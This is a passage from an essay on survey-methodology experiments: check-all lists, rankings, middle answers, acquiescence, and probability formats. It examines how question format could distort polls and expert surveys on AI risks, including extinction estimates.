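Most of the questions so far concerned things people had done, owned or experienced. In 2017, Lau and Kennedy's colleagues at Pew asked 4,867 adults which personal traits described them well, again assigning the format at random. On the check-all list, 44% chose "honor and duty are my core values". When people answered about each trait separately, 78% said this one described them, and it moved from fourth place to second among the traits. Lau and Kennedy couldn't give a more precise reason than that vague attitudes are more sensitive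 to format.

Simple mistakes can hardly explain a 34-point gap. If 78% is the true figure, 44% of the people who value honour and duty failed to tick the box. If 44% is the true figure, 61% of the people who don't value them said that they do. It seems more likely that people understood the two formats differently. Someone given a list of traits may pick the few that describe her best, while someone asked only about honour and duty may see no reason to say no. The same could happen with a list of worries about AI.

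The British experiment, by Nicolaas and colleagues, also covered opinions. It asked which of eight measures would reduce poverty, and which of eight things people liked about their neighbourhood. The results combine web surveys and face-to-face interviews, in which people given the check-all version chose from a printed card. The average gap between the two formats was 25 percentage points for the poverty measures and 23 for the neighbourhood features. In the check-all version, 11.5% chose raising income support (a government benefit) as a way to reduce poverty, but 46.1% said yes when asked about it on its own.

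| Who answered, and about what | Check-all list | Item by item | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| American panel members, shopping websites (grid) | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0 points |
| American panel members, shopping websites (separate questions) | 55.4% | 58.5% | 3 points |
| American students, campus life and possessions (2008) | 38.3% | 42.3% | 4 points |
| Panel members in several countries, behaviour and possessions | 44.5% | 51.7% | 7 points |
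| American adults, misfortunes | 24% | 31% | 7 points |
| British adults, good points of their neighbourhood | 49.3% | 72.4% | 23 points |
| British adults, ways to reduce poverty | 35.9% | 60.9% | 25 points |

The two largest gaps are both in opinion questions, but both come from a single British study. Its respondents, face-to-face interviews or question wording might have widened these gaps. The comparison with the other experiments suggests but does not prove that opinions are more sensitive to format. The results for Pew's honour and duty item and the students' descriptions of their campus suggest the same.

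The Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, also provides evidence from political opinions, although not from an experiment. It used to show people a list of immigration policies and ask them to select those they supported. It later made them choose "support" or "oppose" for each policy. According to Good Authority, a political science website, support for more border patrols was 46% in 2017, the last year of the list, and 67% in 2019, the first year of the new format. Support for giving legal status to undocumented immigrants rose from 54% to 64%.

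The two formats were not randomly assigned. People answered them two years apart, and debate over immigration during that time could have changed some minds. But a real shift in opinion doesn't explain these figures well. A move towards tougher policies should have raised support for border patrols and lowered support for legal status, but support for both rose, by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans. The change of format is the more likely cause of most of the increase, though the figures can't show exactly how much.

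### Questions with a known answer

YouGov's 2023 drinks experiment is useful because its twelve drinks included water, which almost everyone has tried. As the first section described, 99% of Americans said they had tried water when asked about each drink separately, but only 93% selected it from a list. The other drinks showed similar drops, from 84% to 74% for wine and from 76% to 64% for champagne. The ranking of the drinks barely changed.

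Young people missed the most boxes. Among adults under 30, 16% failed to select water from the list, compared with 4% who didn't say yes when asked separately. Among those aged 30 to 44, the figures were 11% and 1%, and among older people they were 2% and 0%. A check-all list can therefore make age groups appear to differ when they don't. Suppose half of adults under 30 and half of those 45 and older worry that AI will take jobs, and both groups miss that box as often as they missed water. The list would show 42% of the younger group and 49% of the older group as worried.

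YouGov also asked about twelve experiences and identities, such as having been homeless or having had clinical depression. Half of the sample answered yes or no about themselves. The other half saw a list of people the description might apply to ("Yes, me", "Yes, a family member" and so on) and could select several. The median gap between the two formats was 4 points. The largest was for ever having owned a smartphone, which 90% reported when asked separately and 75% reported on the list. YouGov noted that the higher figure was closer to data from the US Census and other surveys. But some people may have ticked "a friend" on this list and moved on without thinking about themselves, which differs somewhat from how people miss items on a list of worries.

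The check-all list gave the less accurate figure in both cases where answers could be compared with outside knowledge, but both cases concern plain facts. Few earlier studies checked answers against the truth, and Callegaro and colleagues judged them inconclusive.

### Do item-by-item questions produce false yeses?

The main objection to item-by-item questions is that they inflate the number of "yes" answers through acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of what is asked. Callegaro and colleagues proposed this as an alternative to the usual explanation, that people think harder about each item, but allowed that the two could both be true.

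Lau and Kennedy replied that people were unlikely to report something as embarrassing as bankruptcy or addiction treatment by mistake. Their answer choices also repeated the claim ("Yes, has happened to me"), which should discourage an automatic yes. But the largest gap in their experiment was for being overcharged by a mechanic or repairman, which isn't very embarrassing and is partly a matter of judgment. Someone who had never thought of an old repair bill as unfair may decide that it was unfair when asked. The argument from embarrassment is strongest for bankruptcy and addiction treatment, where the gaps were 10 and 4 points.

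As the previous section explained, gaps between the formats should be widest for common items if respondents miss boxes, and widest for rare items if they say yes automatically. The reports of facts and events fit missed boxes better. In Pew's experiment, the gap was 2 points for the rarest event and 12 to 16 points for the two most common. YouGov found a 15-point gap for smartphones but almost none for being vegetarian (6% and 5%).

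The British opinion results look different. Only 5.1% of people ticked stronger trade union rights as a way to reduce poverty, but 26.3% said yes when Nicolaas and colleagues asked about it separately. If missed boxes were the only cause, four out of five people who held this opinion would have overlooked it on a list of eight. Automatic yeses alone don't explain the results well either. About 22% of people who didn't think stronger union rights would reduce poverty would have had to say yes anyway, compared with 51% of those who didn't think better access to childcare would.

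Nicolaas and colleagues found a more likely explanation when they interviewed 37 of their respondents again and asked them to talk through their answers. Many were between yes and no. They thought a measure might work, or that it would depend on how the government did it, and most of them had answered yes. Others had hardly thought about their answers. One said, "To tell you the truth, I just clicked it". These careless answers were also nearly always yes.

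A "yes" to an opinion question may therefore mean that the respondent agrees, partly agrees or has no real opinion. Counting a hesitant yes is reasonable if the pollster wants to find everyone with at least some concern about an AI risk, but if the aim is to find people with a settled worry, the item-by-item figure will be too high. A check-all list doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves out many hesitant people along with some who are certain but missed the box.

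This also helps explain why students didn't move from "yes" to "neutral" when Smyth and colleagues offered a neutral option. On the question about sports teams, most of those who chose "neutral" would otherwise have said no. It is easier for a lukewarm person to say he isn't a fan of the university's rowing team than to say that reducing discrimination would do nothing about poverty. Which way undecided people lean probably depends on the question, so a test on sports teams doesn't show which way they lean on AI.

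A general tendency to say "support" could explain why the item-by-item format raised support for both a conservative and a liberal immigration policy in both parties. Good Authority defended the item-by-item figures by arguing that random answers wouldn't have produced this pattern. That is correct, because random answers would have pulled both figures towards 50%, whereas support for border patrols rose past 50% to 67% and support for legal status moved further above 50%.

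Researchers could test for automatic yeses more directly by asking a random half of the sample to answer yes or no to "AI will reduce the number of jobs" and the other half to "AI will not reduce the number of jobs". If everyone has a view and answers carefully, the two shares of yeses should add up to 100%. A total of 120% would mean that many people were agreeing with whichever statement they saw.

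Despite their doubts, Nicolaas and colleagues recommended yes-or-no questions until other researchers had repeated their work. Pew adopted a policy of asking item-by-item questions in its online surveys whenever possible. The evidence supports that choice for questions about facts. When the questions are about opinions, the item-by-item format at least lets researchers tell whether a person answered, but the higher figures it produces aren't necessarily more accurate.

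### A check-all list about AI

None of these experiments compared the two formats on the risks or benefits of AI, so any estimate of the gap for AI worries has to come from other subjects. Most such worries concern the future and call for a judgment, so they are more like opinions about reducing poverty than memories of a bankruptcy. A gap well above Pew's 8 points would not be surprising. The British figure of about 25 points shows how large it could be, but that figure is based on too few questions to be used to correct AI polls.

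Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults included a check-all question about AI. It asked, "which of the following technologies, if any, uses artificial intelligence (AI)?" (*Appendix B* of their report). Respondents could select any of ten technologies, shown in random order, or "none of the above". Zhang and Dafoe randomly replaced "artificial intelligence" with "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics" for some respondents. The 493 people who saw the AI version selected an average of 4.6 technologies. Sixty-three percent chose virtual assistants such as Siri, but 36% chose Google Search and 28% chose film and book recommendations.

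Some people may not have known that Google Search uses AI, and others may have missed the box. The robotics version helps to separate these explanations, because two of its ten items had "robots" in their names. Only 62% of the people who saw this version ticked "social robots that can interact with humans", and 68% ticked "industrial robots used in manufacturing". Few people are likely to think that industrial robots don't use robotics, so most of those who left that box blank probably missed it. About a third of people left each of the two boxes blank, compared with the 7% who missed water in YouGov's experiment.

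Zhang and Dafoe suspected inattention, so they checked whether people who rushed through the survey ticked fewer boxes. *Appendix C* reports the result as a regression, a formula fitted to the data. It predicts the number of ticks from the time *T* that a person took over the whole survey, in minutes, and from the distance between that time and the median of 13 minutes. For people who saw the AI version, the formula is:

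items ticked = 3.58 + 0.14 × *T* − 0.14 × |*T* − 13|

Below 13 minutes, the formula's two time terms add together, so it predicts about 0.28 fewer ticks for each minute less that a respondent took. Above 13 minutes, the terms cancel out, so extra time doesn't change the prediction. It predicts 3.2 ticks for someone who finished in five minutes and 5.4 for someone who took either 13 or 30 minutes. Faster respondents were also less likely to tick the two kinds of robot in the robotics version.

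This correlation is consistent with inattentive people leaving boxes empty, but people with little interest in technology may both hurry through a survey about AI and actually believe that fewer products use it. That explanation works less well for the robots, which anyone could identify from their names. The time also covers the whole survey, so it only roughly indicates how carefully someone read this list. Because Zhang and Dafoe varied the term but always used the check-all format, their results can't show how many of the empty boxes would have been "yes" answers if they had asked about each technology separately.

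## Experiments on capped lists, rankings, either-or questions and open questions

Capped lists, rankings, either-or questions and open questions measure different things, so there is no reason to expect their percentages to match. But other findings might be the same across formats, such as which worry comes first, how groups differ and whether concern is rising.

*A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1988) examined the hypothesis that the links among people's answers, and between answers and traits such as education, stay the same whichever question format the researcher uses. If so, a poll could exaggerate how many people worry about AI and still show correctly which groups worry most.

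Split-sample experiments can show whether format affects answers, but they usually can't show which format measures opinions best, as Kalton and Schuman (1982) noted in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*.

### Open questions and lists

Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott ran the best-known comparison of an open question with a list, in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion* (1987). They asked some Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Others heard the same question followed by four problems, chosen because hardly anyone volunteered them: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. The interviewers told these respondents that they could name a different problem.

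Only 2.4% of people who answered the open question named any of the four problems, but 60% of those who heard the list chose one of them. The share naming public schools was about 1% on the open question and 32% with the list. Inviting people to name something else did little to prevent this, probably because they took the list as a guide to the kind of answer the interviewer wanted.

Neither figure shows the true level of concern, because the open question allowed only one answer and a different list of four neglected problems might have drawn just as many responses.

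In their second experiment, Schuman and Scott asked people for the most important national or world events or changes of the past fifty years. About 1% volunteered the invention of the computer. When it appeared on a list with the Second World War, the Vietnam War, the exploration of space and the assassination of President Kennedy, 30% chose it, and it moved from last of the five to first. The word "events" may make people think of wars and assassinations rather than gradual changes. AI could be missing from answers about national problems for the same reason.

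A list of obvious answers has a milder effect. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their choice. Among those who heard a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, while 35% of those asked an open question named it. Only 8% of those who heard the list gave an answer that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those asked the open question.

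Among answers that named one of the five listed issues, the economy's share was 63% with the list (58 out of 92) and 61% without it (35 out of 57). The list mostly seems to have moved people from other issues to those five, without much favouring the economy over the other four. The computer experiment went differently because its list included an item people hadn't thought of.

Open questions therefore measure reasonably well how people rank the issues they already have in mind, but are a poor measure of how they regard other issues. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found experimentally that open answers do, on balance, reflect what is important to people. But a question's wording can still keep people from mentioning an important concern. For years, few Americans named global warming as the most important problem facing the country. Yeager, Larson and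 colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, found more concern about it with a new version of the question.

Open questions also help researchers find out what kinds of answers exist. In 1946, the sociologist Evelyn Duvall asked mothers to name five things that a good child does. About 35 years later, a survey asked an open question about the most important thing for children to learn. *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a working paper that reviewed both sets of answers, found that nearly every category in one had a counterpart in the other, even though the questions were worded quite differently.

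When polls track trends, an open question can pick up a new problem as soon as people start to mention it, whereas a fixed list misses it until the pollster adds it. But if people may give only one answer, a rise in inflation can reduce the share who name each other problem. People may then seem to care less about AI when they have only become more worried about prices.

### Three choices from thirteen

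The best way to measure the effect of a cap would be to give random groups the same list and wording, but let them choose one item, three, five or as many as they like. The available evidence on caps is much more limited. The most useful comparison comes from an experiment on rankings and ratings in which the ranking happened to begin with a capped list.

The experiment was part of the 1980 General Social Survey, a face-to-face survey of American adults. About two-thirds of respondents saw a card listing thirteen qualities that a child might have and chose the three most desirable. They then picked the most desirable of those three, the three least important of all thirteen, and the single least important. The rest rated each quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". Alwin and Krosnick compared the results in *The measurement of values in surveys*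 (1985). The figures below come from the working paper, which covers 655 parents who ranked the qualities and 318 who rated them.

| Quality | Chosen among the three most desirable | Rated "extremely important" |
|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 66% | 66% |
| Has good sense and sound judgment | 41% | 40% |
| Is responsible | 34% | 38% |
| Obeys parents | 32% | 45% |
| Has self-control | 14% | 36% |
| Is neat and clean | 6% | 25% |
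| Is a good student | 6% | 24% |
| Acts as a child should | 3% | 25% |

The two most popular qualities scored almost the same in both formats, while the least popular lost most of their support when parents could pick only three. About a quarter of parents called neatness extremely important in a child, but only 6% put it in their top three. Parents who rated the qualities called an average of 4.4 of them extremely important, so a limit of three left some out, mainly those that few people put first. If the same happens with AI risks, a capped list will exaggerate the gap between the leading worry and the rest.

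The exact match for honesty is partly luck, because it depends on counting only "extremely important" answers. The average rating of all thirteen qualities was slightly above "very important", and counting "very important" answers too would have made every rating figure far higher than the matching figure from the capped list. The questions were also worded differently, as one group chose the "most desirable" qualities and the other judged importance.

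The thirteen qualities fell in a fairly similar order in the two columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. The exceptions were in the middle. Obedience was fourth among the capped choices but second among the ratings, and self-control moved from ninth to sixth. Only 318 people gave ratings, so chance could explain some of this movement, but it is still a reason for caution about polls that put one AI risk a few points ahead of another.

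In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (1987), Krosnick and Alwin asked people to choose three of the same thirteen qualities and reversed the order on the card for some respondents. People were more likely to choose a quality when it came early, and the effect was larger among people with less education and a smaller vocabulary. A capped list therefore doesn't always identify people's strongest concerns, particularly if the items are always in the same order.

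Neither experiment measured how a cap affects trends. But when people can choose only three worries, a new or growing one could displace an older one, much as inflation can displace other answers to an open question.

### Rankings and ratings

Alwin and Krosnick also used the 1980 experiment to compare ranking the qualities with rating each one. The orders by average rank and average rating had a correlation of 0.97, with honesty first and acting as a child should last in both. Earlier studies of other values had found similar agreement for whole samples but less for individuals, mainly because ratings allow ties.

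Average scores were more spread out in the rankings than in the ratings. With both formats scored from 0 to 4, the average ratings ran from 2.7 to 3.6, because most parents thought most of the qualities were important. The average ranking scores ran from 0.8 to 3.1. A ranking produces a wide spread whenever people broadly agree on the order, even if they see little difference between the first item and the last.

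Correlations between items changed most of all. Parents who gave one quality a high rating tended to give the others high ratings too, so all the correlations were positive. In a ranking this can't happen. Everyone's ranks add up to the same total, so moving one item up means moving another down. If people rank *J* items, and the ranks of each item vary by the same amount, then

average correlation between two items = −1 / (*J* − 1)

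When people rank four items, the average correlation between the items' ranks is −0.33 whatever people believe. If people ranked their worries about job loss, misinformation, privacy and loss of control, those who ranked job loss higher might seem to worry less about loss of control. That could reflect a real difference between people, but some negative correlation would appear even if everyone who worried about one risk also worried about the other.

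The form-resistant correlation hypothesis clearly fails here, and it also held up poorly for group differences. Alwin and Krosnick were interested in the sociologist Melvin Kohn's theory that middle-class parents value self-direction, such as good judgment and curiosity, while working-class parents value conformity, such as obedience and good manners. Self-direction and conformity were opposite ends of a single scale in the rankings, but in the ratings they were two separate tendencies with a correlation of +0.68, so parents who valued one usually also valued the other.

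The researchers then measured how well a parent's education, occupation, income, race and religion predicted where the parent stood between self-direction and conformity. These traits explained 44% of the variation in the rankings and 27% in the ratings. Better-educated parents leaned more towards self-direction in both formats, but the link was stronger in the rankings. Protestants valued self-direction less than other parents did in the rankings but slightly more in the ratings, although the second difference could easily be due to chance.

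*The Measurement of Values for Children* suggests a reason. People use rating scales differently, and some call nearly everything "extremely important". Ratings mix this habit with what people value, while rankings remove it. The paper therefore leans towards rankings, partly because their results fit the expected class differences better. That fit is weak support, since Kohn had used rankings to find those differences. Kalton and Schuman warned that a result can match a theory because of how it was measured. Others, including Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, argued that ratings are more valid.

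I think the choice between ratings and rankings depends on what the pollster wants to compare. Suppose women score every AI risk two points higher than men on a ten-point scale. Ratings will show that women are more worried about every risk, while rankings will show no difference, because adding two points to every score leaves the order unchanged. But if women score higher only because they are more willing to use the top of the scale, the rankings are correct and the ratings show a gap in concern that doesn't exist. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the gap is real.

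Rankings also take more effort than ratings. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites an estimate that they take three times as long. The extra effort may be useful if it makes people think about their priorities, but it also gives them a reason to stop trying.

### Random answers in rankings

Atsusaka and Kim measured how many people stop trying when asked to rank items. They asked 1,082 American adults to rank their political party, race, gender and religion by importance to their identity. They also asked them to order four communities by size, namely household, neighbourhood, city or town, and state. Only 754 (69.7%) ordered the communities correctly.

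Four items can be put in 24 orders, so someone answering at random has a 1 in 24 chance of being right. Atsusaka and Kim allowed for this lucky group as follows:

share answering properly = (0.697 − 1/24) / (1 − 1/24) = 0.684

The other 31.6% apparently answered at random. Answers to the identity question showed signs of the same behaviour. The researchers shuffled the items for each person, so if everyone had answered properly, about 4.2% should have left them in the order shown. Instead, 8.8% did, and another 6.7% exactly reversed it.

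Shuffling the items prevents random answers from favouring any one of them, but those answers still pull every average rank towards the middle, as the formula for random answers in an earlier section implies. With 31.6% of answers at random, an AI risk with a true average rank of 1.5 out of 4 would appear to average about 1.8. After Atsusaka and Kim corrected for this, gender still ranked highest on average and party lowest, but the gap between them was about one and a half times as large.

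Group differences shrank in much the same way. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to give one common ordering (gender, race, party, religion). The predicted difference between the most liberal and the most conservative of otherwise similar people was 16 percentage points in the raw data and 25 points after the correction. If a poll finds little difference between groups in how they rank AI risks, the true difference may therefore be larger. Careless answers can also distort trends, because if more people answer carelessly in the second year, respondents' priorities will seem to have become more even.

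The correction assumes that the same share of people answered at random in both questions. Atsusaka and Kim placed the two questions next to each other and gave them a similar form to make this more plausible. They had less confidence in the common practice of dropping everyone who fails an attention check, because failing one check in their survey was only weakly correlated with failing another (0.25). People's attention varies during a survey, so someone who fails a check may still have answered the ranking carefully.

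The corrected figures describe people who answered properly. If the others would have given similar rankings with more effort, the corrected figures apply to everyone. But Atsusaka and Kim show that if the others were really indifferent between the items, the uncorrected averages are right for the population as a whole. Complete indifference seems unlikely for identity, but it is much more plausible for someone asked to rank algorithmic bias against loss of control, who may never have thought about either.

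### Adding a middle answer

Some people who are asked an either-or question favor neither side. A pollster can offer them an answer such as "about equal" or leave them to volunteer it. Schuman and Presser ran several experiments on this choice and described the results in *The Measurement of a Middle Position in Attitude Surveys* (1980). They later published the data in *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (2006), which covers more than 200 experiments in 34 surveys.

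Offering a middle answer typically led an extra 10 to 20% of the sample to choose it. Few people volunteer a middle answer that the interviewer hasn't mentioned, even when it suits them. The extra people came from both sides roughly in proportion, so the balance usually stayed about the same. Adding the middle answer also generally made little difference to how answers varied with people's characteristics.

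Suppose an either-or question finds that 60% of people expect AI to do more harm than good and 40% expect more good than harm. If a new middle answer draws a fifth of each side, the result will be 48% harm, 32% good and 20% in between. Nobody has changed their mind, and the ratio of harm to good is still three to two, but a headline could no longer say that most people expect more harm than good.

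The ratio would change if the middle answer appealed more to one side. If all 20% who chose it had come from the people who expected harm, the two sides would have tied at 40%. Schuman and Presser's experiments suggest that such a lopsided shift is less likely, but they covered political issues of the 1970s, not AI.

A trend is reliable only if the pollster offers the same answer choices each time. Adding a middle answer partway through a series would make both hope and fear appear to fall. When one AI poll has a middle answer and another doesn't, the ratio between the two sides is a better basis for comparison than the share on either side.

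The result of an either-or question also depends on the alternative offered. In 2002, Pew Research Center asked Americans which of two areas President Bush should concentrate on, and 52% chose domestic policy while 34% chose foreign policy. When the alternative was "the war on terrorism" instead, only 33% chose domestic policy and 52% chose the war on terrorism. The war on terrorism was part of foreign policy, so logically the broader option should have been at least as popular. A question that sets "economic growth" against "AI safety" could well produce a different winner from one that sets it against "preventing AI disasters".

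### Agree-disagree statements

Many polls present a single statement and ask whether people agree with it. As with item-by-item questions, the risk is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Schuman and Presser tested this by giving opposite statements about crime to two comparable groups. In one group, 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness. In the other, 56.8% agreed that social conditions were more to blame. The two figures add up to 116%, a sign of acquiescence.

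In a third group, which chose between the two sides, 46.4% blamed individuals and 53.6% blamed social conditions. Acquiescence had changed both the percentages and which side was ahead, so a pollster using the agree-disagree format could have reported that most Americans blame individuals or that most blame society, depending on which statement the pollster wrote.

Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (2023, corrected in 2025), applied the same test to beliefs about political facts, rumours and conspiracies. In six surveys in the United States and China, they asked 53 questions in two versions. One version might ask whether Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump, and the other whether he had not. They compared the share who said yes to the first with the share who said no to the second, since both answers express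 the same belief.

For every question but one, the belief appeared more common in the original version than in the reversed version, and some of the gaps were large. In 2016 the director of the FBI told Congress about newly found emails in the investigation of Hillary Clinton. When asked about this, 64% of people said it was true that he had done so, but only 22% rejected a statement that he had not. Twenty-four percent agreed that regular people sometimes need to be "a little violent" to make sure votes are counted correctly, while 12% disagreed with the opposite statement. Paying people for correct answers to factual questions did not remove the gaps.

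Hill and Roberts propose correcting for acquiescence by averaging the results from the two versions. If acquiescence raises the share in the first version by as much as it lowers the share in the second, the average is the true share and half the gap is the size of the bias. For the statement about violence, this gives an estimated share of 18% and a bias of 6 points. For Schuman and Presser's crime question, it gives 51.4% blaming individuals, about five points more than the either-or question did.

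The equal-bias assumption is plausible for common beliefs but not for rare ones. Suppose 5% of people believe that AI is secretly running the government, and a random fifth of the population says yes to anything. Among everyone else, 5% say yes because they believe the statement, which is 4% of the population. Adding the automatic yeses brings the total to 24%. When people are asked about the opposite statement, the automatic yeses count as disbelief, so only the 4% are counted as believers. The average of the two results is 14%, nearly three times the true share.

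If some people really do agree with everything, and their actual beliefs are like everyone else's, a different formula recovers the truth:

true share = lower figure / (1 − gap between the versions)

In the invented example this is 4% / 0.8, or 5%. For the real statement about violence, it is 12% / 0.88, or about 14% instead of 18%. For the crime question it is 51.7%, almost the same as the average, because the two corrections agree when about half the population holds a belief. We don't know which account of acquiescence is more accurate. Hill and Roberts acknowledge theirs is untested and recommend publishing the results of both versions, which lets readers see how much depends on the correction.

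Acquiescence also distorted differences between groups. In a set of widely reported fake news stories, people were more likely to believe the ones that suited their politics, but this link was 45% weaker when Hill and Roberts used the opposite statements. They found the most acquiescence among people who were very liberal or very conservative, so the usual format may have exaggerated the influence of politics on belief.

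Hill and Roberts first reported that less educated people were more prone to acquiescence, as earlier researchers had found. But the survey company had recorded the education of 14 people as −3105, a code for a missing answer, and the analysis treated it as a number. When Hill and Roberts corrected the mistake, the relationship reversed, and the most educated people appeared to agree most readily. The correction did not change their main conclusions.

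*Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports a 2025 repeat of the experiment on two online panels, designed to find out why. On the original platform, the average gap between the versions was about 12 percentage points, and people who said they had a postgraduate degree again acquiesced the most. On a panel with better quality control, the gap was about 5 points and education made no difference. The most likely explanation is that some careless or dishonest respondents on the original platform claimed degrees they didn't have and then clicked "true". The pattern was weaker but still present among people who passed all the attention checks.

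The size of a format effect can therefore depend on the sample. An agree-disagree question about AI might overstate how common a belief is by a few points on one panel and by more than ten on another. A surprising result about a small group, such as people with doctorates who expect AI to destroy humanity, may also come largely from respondents who don't belong to it.

Researchers disagree about what should replace agree-disagree questions. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* favours showing people both statements and asking which is more likely to be true, so that there is no single statement to agree with. Hill and Roberts tried their own multiple-choice version and found no evidence that it was better. Pew Research Center recommends a choice between two statements, after an experiment in which that format changed both the overall result and the differences between more and less educated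 people. For AI, pairing "AI will reduce the number of jobs" with "AI will not reduce the number of jobs" avoids automatic agreement without introducing a new subject. Pairing the first statement with "AI will make people richer" would introduce one, since a person can reasonably believe both.

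## Experiments on questions that ask for the probability of AI outcomes

Few people have a figure in mind for the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and the form of the question can change their answer by far more than any format changes the share of people who endorse a statement. Asking for a probability does avoid acquiescence, because respondents have no statement to agree with. A number also seems clearer than "somewhat concerned", the kind of answer that polls about human survival usually collect.

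### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The largest known effect comes from a survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament compared experts on global risks with *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

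The institute also put the extinction questions to 912 college graduates. Their median answers were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, 2024) that his first thought was that the institute could have asked random people on the internet instead of experts, since the public's answers fell between those of the two expert groups.

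The institute then went back to the same sample and asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of human extinction. Before asking, it showed them about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million).

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Reduction |
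|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million chance to about 270. A government weighing the cost of a safety rule could reach opposite decisions depending on which estimate it used.

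The ratio between the two risks changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second. As with check-all lists, a change of format seems to affect the relative size of two answers less than their absolute size, although two pairs of medians are weak evidence for this.

### The scale and the examples changed together

The second survey differed from the first in both its scale and its examples, so the result doesn't show how much either one contributed.

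The scale could affect answers because people mostly see percentages in the middle of the range, such as a 30% chance of rain, and see "1 in X" when they read about lotteries. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may write 1% on a percentage scale and 1 in a million on a "1 in X" scale to express the same belief.

The examples could affect people's answers by teaching them what small probabilities look like. Karger suspects that many people who give a low number don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. But including such rare events in the list also hints at the kind of answer the researcher expects. In later work, the institute removed the lowest probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest one left. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. In the second case, their number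 depended on where the list ended.

A third difference was the order of the questions. Everyone answered in percentages first, so some may have lowered their second answers because they had thought about the subject for longer, or because being asked again suggested that their first answer was wrong. This seems unlikely to explain much of a 600,000-fold change, but the institute could have ruled it out by randomly assigning each person to only one version.

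A reader of the institute's announcement suggested a way to separate the effect of the scale from that of the examples. One group would see rare events written as percentages, such as a 0.0003% chance of dying from lightning. The other would see common events written as odds, such as the 1-in-6 chance that a die lands on five. The first group should give lower estimates if the examples matter more, even though it sees percentages, and the second group should if the scale matters more. Adding a group with rare events as odds and a group with common events as percentages would show whether the two effects reinforce each other.

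Both surveys' headline figures are medians, which can hide a split in opinion. Suppose 90% of people answer "1 in 30 million" and 10% answer "1 in 10". The median is 1 in 30 million, but the average probability is 1%. So even with a median that low, some respondents may still have seen a substantial risk.

### Would experts change their answers too?

If AI experts reacted as the public did, their 3% median for AI-caused extinction would mean very little. An employee of the institute, replying to readers in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team, but the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants. Most of the experts already had views on these risks, and superforecasters are more used to probabilities.

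That is plausible, but a much smaller effect would still matter. A critic replied that experts' estimates might fall by a factor of thousands and still change less than the public's. A thousandfold drop would turn 3% into about 1 in 33,000. The institute hadn't yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters when Rodriguez and Harris published their interview in September 2024.

Karger also gave an example of how well-informed people use percentages loosely. A journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she was an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then put it at about 15%, a number that would have made her seem a pessimist to someone who read nothing else.

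How much two groups seem to disagree also depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. At the start of the tournament, AI experts gave a 6% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 and superforecasters gave 0.5%. By the end, these estimates had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank by more than half, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

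### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the best source of randomised comparisons among experts. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who took part in October 2023. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so their forecasts show what researchers believed at the time.

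In one experiment, respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, which the survey defined as machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A random half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (*fixed-probability questions*). The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (*fixed-year questions*).

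Fixed-probability and fixed-year questions should give the same result. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of an AI outcome within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 60. A fixed-probability question might ask her how many years it will take for the chance to reach 50%, and a fixed-year question might ask her for the chance within 20 years. Both questions are about the same beliefs, so if she answers "20 years" to the first, she should answer "50%" to the second.

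The fixed-probability group's answers reached a 50% chance after 17 years, and the fixed-year group's after 34. Fixed-year questions also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, found that the choice of format affected answers to every question that asked for a prediction.

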